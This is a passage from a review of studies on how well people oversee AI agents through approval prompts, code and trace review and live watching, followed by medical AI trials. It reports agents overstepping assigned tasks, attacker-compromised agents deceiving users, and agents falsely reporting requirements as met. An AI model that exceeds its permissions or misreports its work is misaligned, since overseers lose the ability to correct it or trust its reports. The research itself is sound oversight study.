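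Li and colleagues built a system that lets users limit a permission, for instance to searches within one folder. When the agent goes outside the limit, the system asks again, and the user still has to decide whether to allow the action. The system also carries a "sensitive" label over from a file to its compressed copy. It detected 278 of the 291 times an agent went outside a limit in the replayed sessions, though its designers had also defined what counted as going outside.

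### What better prompts achieve

Hossain and colleagues tested whether showing more of the history helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer answered six safe and six unsafe requests from an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing. The volunteers made 960 decisions in all.

The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second screen added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps in time order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of approving. In the invoice example, it showed the user's restriction word for word, stated that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, and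 highlighted the steps that supported this. The volunteer had to decide whether that broke the restriction.

The last column of the table shows d′, calculated from each group's pooled answers. d′ measures how well reviewers tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests refused | Median time per decision | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 1.3 |
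| Exact details added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 1.4 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 1.6 |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 1.8 |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the plain prompt to 76% with the organised screen, partly because volunteers refused more readily. If volunteers with the organised screen had refused only 8.3% of safe requests, as those with the plain prompt did, their d′ would imply a catch rate of about 65%. By this estimate, roughly two thirds of the improvement came from better telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and one third from refusing more often.

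The organised screen also takes twice as long per decision as the plain prompt, or about 55 minutes instead of 27 for someone who answers 100 requests a day. The volunteers rated both screens that included the full history as much more demanding than the plain prompt. False denials become a larger burden when danger is rare. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and the volunteers' rates still held, the organised screen would stop three more unsafe requests than the plain prompt and refuse 58 more safe ones. Both numbers would probably be lower in practice, because people refuse less when danger is rare.

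Most of the fall in unsafe approvals came from adding information, and the benefit of organising it is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the organised screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. They had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. The time saved compared with the log was also uncertain, ranging from almost nothing to 11 seconds.

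For cumulative violations, volunteers approved 22 of 80 with the organised screen and 29 of 80 with the log. But for violations that depended on a link across several steps, they approved 7 of 30 with each. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better. These groups are too small to be conclusive.

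The volunteers always saw correct statements about consequences. In a real product, a program would have to produce these statements, and a reviewer who trusts a wrong one could be worse off than a reviewer who sees none. Hossain and colleagues built such a program, which records every action and tracks which files derive from which. In scripted tests, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised false alerts on 5 of 120 safe requests. Eighty of the violations were cumulative, and the program caught 69 of these, but only 16 when it kept no record of earlier steps.

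They also let the program block requests without a person. Two small language models acting as agents carried out unauthorised actions in 110 of 240 attack runs without the program and in 13 with it. The number of safe tasks they completed fell only from 214 to 206 of 240. But the program depends on complete records. When some were missing, it caught 51 of the 80 cumulative violations, and blocking every request it couldn't assess reduced the completion of safe tasks to 77%.

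### Why the catch rates differ so much

A third experiment falls between the other two. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and 5.9% of those the task required.

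| Experiment | What people were doing | Requests per person | Share that were unsafe or unauthorised | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coding, with prompts along the way | Varied, over 50 for some | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, plain prompt | Reviewing requests | 12 | 50% | 45.0% |
| Yan, approving every action | Supervising an assistant | 18 | 39% | 59.6% |
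| Hossain and colleagues, organised screen | Reviewing requests | 12 | 50% | 75.8% |

The difficulty of the requests can't explain this pattern. Anthropic's testers caught the least even though the danger they had to spot was the most obvious, while two thirds of the unsafe requests in the approval-screen study were cumulative.

The participants' role is a more likely explanation. Hossain and colleagues asked volunteers only to approve or deny requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were there to code, so each prompt interrupted their work. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate with the help of an agent that an attacker had compromised. Very few noticed anything wrong. The researchers argue that people who delegate a task tend to ask whether it is done rather than whether it is safe.

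The share of unsafe requests matters too, because even an attentive reviewer should refuse less readily when danger is rare. Suppose a reviewer can tell dangerous requests from safe ones as well as the volunteers who saw the plain prompt (the same d′), and a miss is ten times as bad as a false denial. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, the reviewer's best threshold would catch only about 12% of the dangerous ones, compared with the volunteers' 45%. That is close to Anthropic's 13.6%, but the match depends on the assumed ten-to-one weighting, and a blatant command should be easier to recognise.

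The number of requests also differs, and 12 or 18 may be too few to cause much fatigue. Reducing the number further did not help in Yan's experiment. For another 44 participants, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to them, including all seven that went beyond the task. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, a slightly smaller share than the people who answered all 18 requests. A third group set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved two thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about.

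The experiments also differ in what counts as a miss. In Yan's experiment, 88% of the people who approved each action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. The task included neither action, but many people may have wanted the phone call, in which case their approval was a real authorisation. Even people asked to judge risk directly often disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions as risky or not, and their agreement scored 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

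None of these experiments varied the reviewer's role, the share of unsafe requests and the workload separately, so they can't show how much each contributes. In visual search, rarity alone makes people miss more targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) confirmed Wolfe's finding that a burst of frequent targets with feedback helps. In the study, 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. Scattering extra images with a T among the ordinary ones worked about as well as a burst, and neither reliably increased false alarms.

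Follow-up experiments suggested that the extra images helped by making targets seem more common, and that the benefit was mostly limited to the kind of target planted. If the same holds for approval prompts, planting fake branch deletions among an agent's requests might help users catch real ones, but would do little to help them notice an agent sending out passwords.

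## Experiments on reviewing finished work and watching an agent run

Many people never see an approval prompt. Instead, they review an agent's finished work, read a record of its steps, or watch it run. All three give them more information than the text of a single command, which might help them catch more problems.

### Silent defects in finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to build six short functions with a coding agent. The agent edited the file directly. Participants could then read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or change the code by hand. They worked in two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent's code was correct for one task, silently wrong for another and visibly wrong for the third.

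Visibly wrong code failed a set of automatic checks, while silently wrong code passed them. Participants could not move on until their code passed, and the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

In one task, the function had to subtract a member's refunds from their charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance wasn't zero. Participants fixed this defect 9 times out of 12. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes whenever one ended exactly as the next began, and only 1 participant in 12 fixed the defect. The catch rate in this experiment therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

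Participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round (28%) and in 18 of 35 in the second (51%). Between the rounds they saw how their first three solutions had scored, and many learned that code they had trusted was wrong. Few users of a coding agent get such feedback, so the first-round figure is probably closer to the rate in ordinary use. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

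Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

A recent visible failure may also have helped participants resolve silent defects, but only briefly. When the silent defect came immediately after visibly wrong code, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 tasks. When one correct solution came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11, and those 11 tasks came from only six people. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well whether the visible failure came before or after the silent defect. Dissanayake and colleagues call the short-lived effect suggestive. If it is real, users of a reliable agent see few failures that remind them to check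 its work, and each reminder stops helping after the next correct solution.

### Checking without finding

Participants who missed defects were usually confident. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Learning their scores made participants better at finding defects in the second round but barely changed how confident they were.

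Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect and found that the participants hadn't just approved the code without checking it.

| What the participant did | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
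| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. The largest drop was between the first two rows. In 23 tasks, people reran the example they had been given or told the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five others, they misread evidence that was on their screen.

Rubber-stamping therefore explains few of these misses, since participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only six tasks. In Anthropic's approval experiment, by contrast, testers approved most of the planted commands while busy with something else. Telling these programmers to review the code would have achieved little, because nearly all of them already did, but they needed to know what could go wrong. In the second round they checked no more often than in the first, but they targeted their checks better and recognised 54% of the defects instead of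 31%.

A company can't easily tell from its staff's activity whether they are reviewing an agent's work. Participants who resolved a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who didn't, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished the two groups. Successful reviewers also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), but repairing a defect takes time too, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

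Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they resolved. Some of this difference may be hindsight, since people who find a defect may take that as evidence that they looked hard.

### When an attacker has compromised the agent

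The 303 participants in Li and colleagues' study of compromised agents relied on an agent that was also deceiving them. This is a harder problem than an ordinary coding mistake, which leaves the rest of the agent's work trustworthy. Each participant completed three of nine scenarios, which included medical reports, travel bookings and code review. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving a problem. Participants counted as identifying the problem only if they described what had happened.

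With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% perceived a problem and 2.7% identified it correctly. These figures cover what people reported noticing, so they are not strictly catch rates. Someone who noticed nothing might still have rejected the agent's recommendation for another reason.

Stronger warnings helped. With a permanent reminder beside each of the agent's answers, 20% of people perceived a problem. With an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output looked suspicious, 25% did, and the share who correctly identified it rose to 17.2%. The size of these gains is uncertain because the paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes. Three quarters of the people who got the alert reported nothing unusual, although it appeared at the right moment. To show such an alert, a real product would need software that could recognise suspicious output, and the company could have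 that software block the action instead.

The alert worked best where people could easily verify the output. Perception rose from 6% with the opening warning to 40% with the alert in the cover-letter scenario, and from 10% to 50% in a web search. When people had to check a travel itinerary or a set of emails, it rose only from 8% or 9% to 15%. An interruption gives people a reason to check the output, but they may still have no practical way to find out what is wrong.

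Many people who missed the attack said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and some explained that the warnings made the system seem well protected.

Technical expertise gave no visible protection here. With the opening warning, 6.8% of participants with advanced technical expertise perceived a problem, compared with 9.6% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and argue that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust the way it works. The gap is small, though, and could be chance. The result is compatible with the apparent benefit of expertise in the Python study. Knowing Python helps someone find a fault in Python code but does little to help them notice that someone has tampered with the material the agent read.

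Confidence didn't predict who would notice the attacks in this study either. Before the task, 75% of participants felt able to spot problems with AI, but the more confident and less confident groups each noticed between 8% and 9% of the attacks. People who distrusted the agent's output during the task noticed far more (23% against 7%), but noticing something odd would itself lower their trust. Results for trust measured beforehand were mixed, so the study can't show that training people to be sceptical would protect them.

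### Reading back through an agent's steps

Agents commonly show a trace, a record of their plan, actions and reasons, so that users can see how the agent reached a result. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find errors using traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent browses the web under a person's supervision.

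In one study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Participants noticed the estimate in half of those cases, but none of them reached the right answer. They found the agent's trace long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

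Some apparent errors depended on what the user wanted. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations. On another task, one of those three saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was "probably good enough". These questions concern what the user authorises, so a reviewer can settle them without detecting any error.

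The researchers then tried three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative, and participants' explanations are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows a reasonable plan without showing that a step went wrong.

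In the last study, the researchers built the checklist into the full trace and linked each item to the screenshots and text behind it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary trace for four answers and the new display for the other four.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
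| Confidence when rightly accepting an answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when wrongly accepting an answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages work out to participants catching 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The gain came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the ordinary trace and none with the new display.

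The new display did change how confident people were. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt gave some indication that an answer was wrong. With the new display, that difference disappeared. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues stress that their samples are small. The true effect on confidence in wrong answers could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large, and the display might not save any time.

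One likely cause is that the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. In the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the statements about consequences were always true, and people did catch more. A better display may help only to the extent that its contents are independent of the agent. A checklist that repeats the agent's claims gives users the same evidence twice, much like the double counting in Amin and colleagues' model.

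A trace also leaves out what the agent didn't do. Participants wanted to know which sources it had skipped and what it had looked for without success. One complained that users could "only validate by the path they go through". Participants could search the web themselves, and many redid the task. This may have narrowed the gap between the displays, and it used up the time the agent was meant to save.

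### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, compared doing a task oneself with overseeing an agent doing it. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that steers users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and oversaw eight performed by Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. While overseeing, they watched recordings of the agent, which they could pause, or skip if they disagreed with what it was doing.

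Overseers avoided ten of the patterns more often than people working alone, four equally often and two less often. (The paper's text reports 14 improvements, but its table shows ten.) Averaged over the 16 patterns, the avoidance rate was 85% for overseers and 72% for people working alone. About 11 people faced each pattern in each condition, so the figures for single patterns are rough.

In an earlier phase, Tang and colleagues had tested Operator with nobody overseeing it. It avoided 11 of the patterns by itself and stopped to ask for confirmation at the other five. The following averages separate these two groups to help show how much of the improvement came from the person.

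| Dark patterns | Person alone avoided | Person overseeing the agent avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 11 that the agent avoided by itself | 90% | 98% |
| 5 at which the agent stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

In the 11 cases, the overseer had little to catch, so most of the credit belongs to the agent. The five cases are a better test of the person. People did better in these as overseers than alone, perhaps because a request for confirmation made them look. But they still let the manipulation succeed almost half the time, even though the agent had stopped and would not have gone ahead without their consent. Overseers did worst on a site that made optional registration look compulsory, where only 25% of them avoided the manipulation, compared with 40% of people working alone.

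Overseers often avoided dark patterns without recognizing them. Many ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This avoids the dark pattern, but the user doesn't get the purchase or subscription they wanted. Tang and colleagues counted how often overseers avoided dark patterns but not what users lost when tasks were abandoned, so some of the benefit may have come with more false denials.

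Watching also narrowed people's attention. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked and never saw the alternatives. Overseers reported noticing nothing manipulative in 66% of cases, slightly more than the 59% when working alone. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, and some missed actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Working out what the agent was doing took attention away from the website, where the manipulation was.

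### Three different demands

People worked on different problems in these experiments, so the catch rates are not a basis for ranking the three ways of overseeing an agent. Someone who reviews a result can ignore how the agent got there, but must know what a correct result looks like and think of a test that a wrong one would fail. They can take their time if nothing irreversible has happened. A reviewer can catch a defect in finished code before anyone uses it, but can only discover the harm from an email that has already been sent.

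Readers need less knowledge of their own to review a trace, because it lays out the steps for them to follow. But they may judge whether the steps sound sensible instead of whether each one succeeded. Of the three methods, only live watching lets a person interrupt an action the agent takes without asking, but the agent sets the pace and determines where on the page the person looks. Watching was easier with Tang and colleagues' recordings than it would be in practice, because participants could pause them at any moment.

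Professionals who review their own work could check more or less carefully than these participants. They know the project and will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. One programmer in the Python study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the work were serious. But one task in three in that study had a silent defect, and half the answers in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study were wrong. A professional who has had months of good results from an agent would expect far fewer errors and check less carefully.

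The Python study is most useful as evidence about knowledge. A professional in a hurry could easily run the same generic tests, especially on a large project rather than a single function. The study is weaker evidence of how often professionals check at all, because its participants had nothing else to do. The trace studies asked people outright whether an answer was correct, which probably made them more attentive than someone returning to a finished task between meetings. In the compromised-agent study, participants played roles such as hiring manager at a fictional company, so they lacked the background that might make a real manager suspicious. The results may still carry over to people who delegate a task to avoid thinking about it. The shoppers on the manipulative websites used invented personal details, so their own privacy was not at risk.

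### A scientist and a team of agents

Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, studied real experiments at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One scientist directed a team of AI agents that ran X-ray experiments on films of tiny particles. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and assigned work to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and wrote reports. The scientist and agents worked together for more than 50 hours over three sessions.

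The researchers kept every message and afterwards used an AI model to reconstruct who had introduced each error and who had caught it first. The three sessions contained 87, 162 and 143 corrections.

| | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Source unclear | 36 | – |

The scientist introduced 5, 9 and 7 errors in the three sessions and caught 17, 14 and 26. The agents caught 85% of all the errors, including 127 of their own. If we leave out errors that people or agents caught in their own work, the scientist caught 55 of the remaining 263, or 21%, while writing fewer than a fifth of the messages.

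The scientist also seems to have caught different kinds of problems than the agents did. Agents mostly diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often saw in a plot that something made no physical sense. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but the plot showed the measurements still falling on a 0.05 mm grid. The setting was correct but had no effect, so checking it again would not have revealed the problem. A specialist agent then found and repaired the fault in the program. The scientist had noticed the problem by comparing the outcome with what it should have been, as the more successful programmers did when they tested refunds.

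The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, including a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. An approval prompt doesn't allow for this two-way checking.

The audit can't show how much safer the scientist made the experiment. It counts only errors that someone caught, so it gives no catch rate for the scientist or the agents. No session ran without the scientist, and the agents might have found some of the 57 errors later on their own. The errors also varied in importance, and more than a third of the corrections only fixed a mistaken statement and required no change to the work. The labels are imperfect too. Human annotators fully confirmed between 62% and 86% of the reconstructed chains of events in the samples they checked. All three sessions depended on one scientist, who was actively steering the experiment and had reason to study every plot. Someone who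 starts an agent and comes back for the result may never look at the output that would reveal an error.

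## Medicine and driving, where both arrangements have been tried

Doctors and drivers worked with AI for years before programmers began approving agents' commands. In both fields, some systems assist a person and others act with nobody checking each decision. Errors in these fields are also easier to count than a coding agent's, because a missed cancer usually turns up later and a serious crash leaves damage that police and insurers record.

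Medical studies use three designs that are easy to confuse. Some compare doctors who use AI with doctors working alone, to test whether the AI helps the doctor. Others compare doctors who use AI with the AI alone, to test whether the doctor helps the AI, which matters more for deciding whether to keep a person in the loop. A third kind gives doctors a wrong AI answer to test whether they catch it.

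### Doctors, AI and the two together

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested 97 doctors on difficult written cases of kidney disease. Doctors in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the doctor's top three. Doctors were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

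Most of the shortfall came from good advice that doctors didn't take. In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, and doctors corrected only 85 of these. Of 69 answers that started out right, only 1 became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. This doesn't show how well doctors resist bad advice, because the 69 seem to be nearly all the answers that started out right, including many where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

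Doctors in the AI group were right 25.4% of the time before they saw any suggestion, compared with 37.2% for the group without AI. The doctors in the AI group may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. Comparing the two groups is therefore a safer measure of the benefit than the AI group's rise from 25.4% to 57.5%.

Two earlier trials followed a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors with only their usual references scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The difference between the two groups of doctors could be chance. In the other trial, by Everett and colleagues, two ways of working with an AI made doctors more accurate, but no more accurate than the AI alone.

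| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |

These results probably overstate what AI could do alone in a clinic, because someone with medical training had already gathered the relevant facts for each written case. Bentegeac and colleagues caution that real clinical information is more fragmented, and that their result can't justify replacing doctors.

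*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors who had to gather the facts themselves. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with difficult cases chosen by the researchers. In about half, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one in 62.3% of consultations without the assistant and 74.6% with it. The AI alone did about as well as the assisted doctors, but it was working from conversations that a doctor had steered. The study lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its affiliations.

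With assistance, accuracy rose by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and fell by 8 in the easiest. Part of this difference is probably an artefact, because the researchers graded difficulty by how well the unassisted doctors had done. If those doctors were lucky on a case, it would count as easy, and the assisted doctors would look worse by comparison.

The same gap also appears in a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited by Medical Economics, in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

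### What doctors do with a wrong answer

The starkest warning about automation bias comes from an older study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to about 20% among the least experienced and 46% among the most experienced. Sánchez classes simulated reading experiments like this one as a signal that needs further testing, not as a demonstrated effect.

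*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice from language models. After a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult suggestions from GPT-4o or use conventional references. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the six cases.

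Doctors who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the other group. Only half the cases contained errors, so the drop in scores on those cases was probably about twice as large as these averages suggest. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of each group consulted it, NEJM Clinician reported. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with flawed advice than with no advice.

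The primary-care simulation came closer to answering that. The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the assisted consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of those (57%). Cusacovich and colleagues also ran the AI in the background during the unassisted consultations, where its leading suggestion was wrong in 47. Doctors who never saw that suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of those (40%). Seeing the suggestion therefore accounts for at most a modest part of the agreement, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

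This overlap limits the doctor's value as a second check. If the doctor would have made the same error without the AI, paying more attention or trusting the AI less would not help, but a laboratory result or a colleague with different knowledge might.

The way an AI presents its answer also seems to matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other groups saw GPT-4's answer as either a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possibilities, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

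| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the top item | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% for the top item |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only the answer. Their higher accuracy must have come partly from better advice, though the reasoning still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for advice quality. The ranked list looks risky. However, the figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed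 between formats.

### Assigning cases to a person or to the AI

If doctors combine AI advice badly with what they know, a hospital could let the AI decide some cases and leave others to a doctor, instead of giving every doctor advice on every case. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how well this would work.

The researchers recruited 227 radiologists to assess past patients' chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with four sets of information: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's predicted probabilities of disease, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. The researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because many of the medical conditions have no definitive test.

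The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists did better when the AI's confidence was very high and worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own assessments and made confident ones less accurate. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also double counted evidence that both they and the AI had used (correlation neglect).

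The clinical history did improve the radiologists' accuracy. This is the study's best argument for keeping them involved, because the AI had not seen the history.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best arrangement for each case, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. The AI's prediction determined whether the case went to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the prediction. Most cases went to the AI alone or a radiologist alone. Many more would have gone to an assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so better training could change which arrangement is best.

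A fact-checking experiment led to similar advice. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction, though showing them the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automation.

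Both schemes depend on the AI detecting when it is likely to be wrong. An overconfident AI would keep cases it should have passed to a person, and no one would see them.

### How Swedish radiologists divided the work with AI

The strongest evidence that AI and doctors can do better together comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, which is the European standard. In the other group, AI determined how many radiologists would read the mammograms and then helped them do so.

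*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the marks stayed hidden until the end of each reading, when radiologists were instructed to turn them on.

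Radiologists, not the AI, decided whether to clear each woman or recall her for further tests, and they could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, their instructions were to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. The table combines results from the two papers with the interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

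| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52,872 | 53,043 |
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 765 | 772 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers with only seven more false alarms, while doing 44% fewer readings. They therefore didn't find more cancers simply by flagging scans more readily. Most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and the radiologists did not find more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

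The gain for patients is less certain than the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% suggests. Random assignment should give both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Any of the difference that isn't due to chance comes from finding cancers earlier. Some of these would have appeared at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Interval cancers fell by 12%, which could be due to chance. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

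MASAI also can't show what the radiologists added, because it compared two radiologists with AI plus one or two radiologists, and no group relied on AI alone. Hiding the marks may have helped by making radiologists form their own view first, but the trial didn't vary this. Its result therefore supports the workflow as a whole and can't be credited to any single part.

### Screening with fewer people, or none

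A Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot went further by letting AI clear women without a radiologist reading their examinations. Their trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (2026), applied two methods to the same 31,301 women. In the first, two radiologists read each examination as usual. In the second, AI classed low-risk examinations, about two thirds of the total, as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

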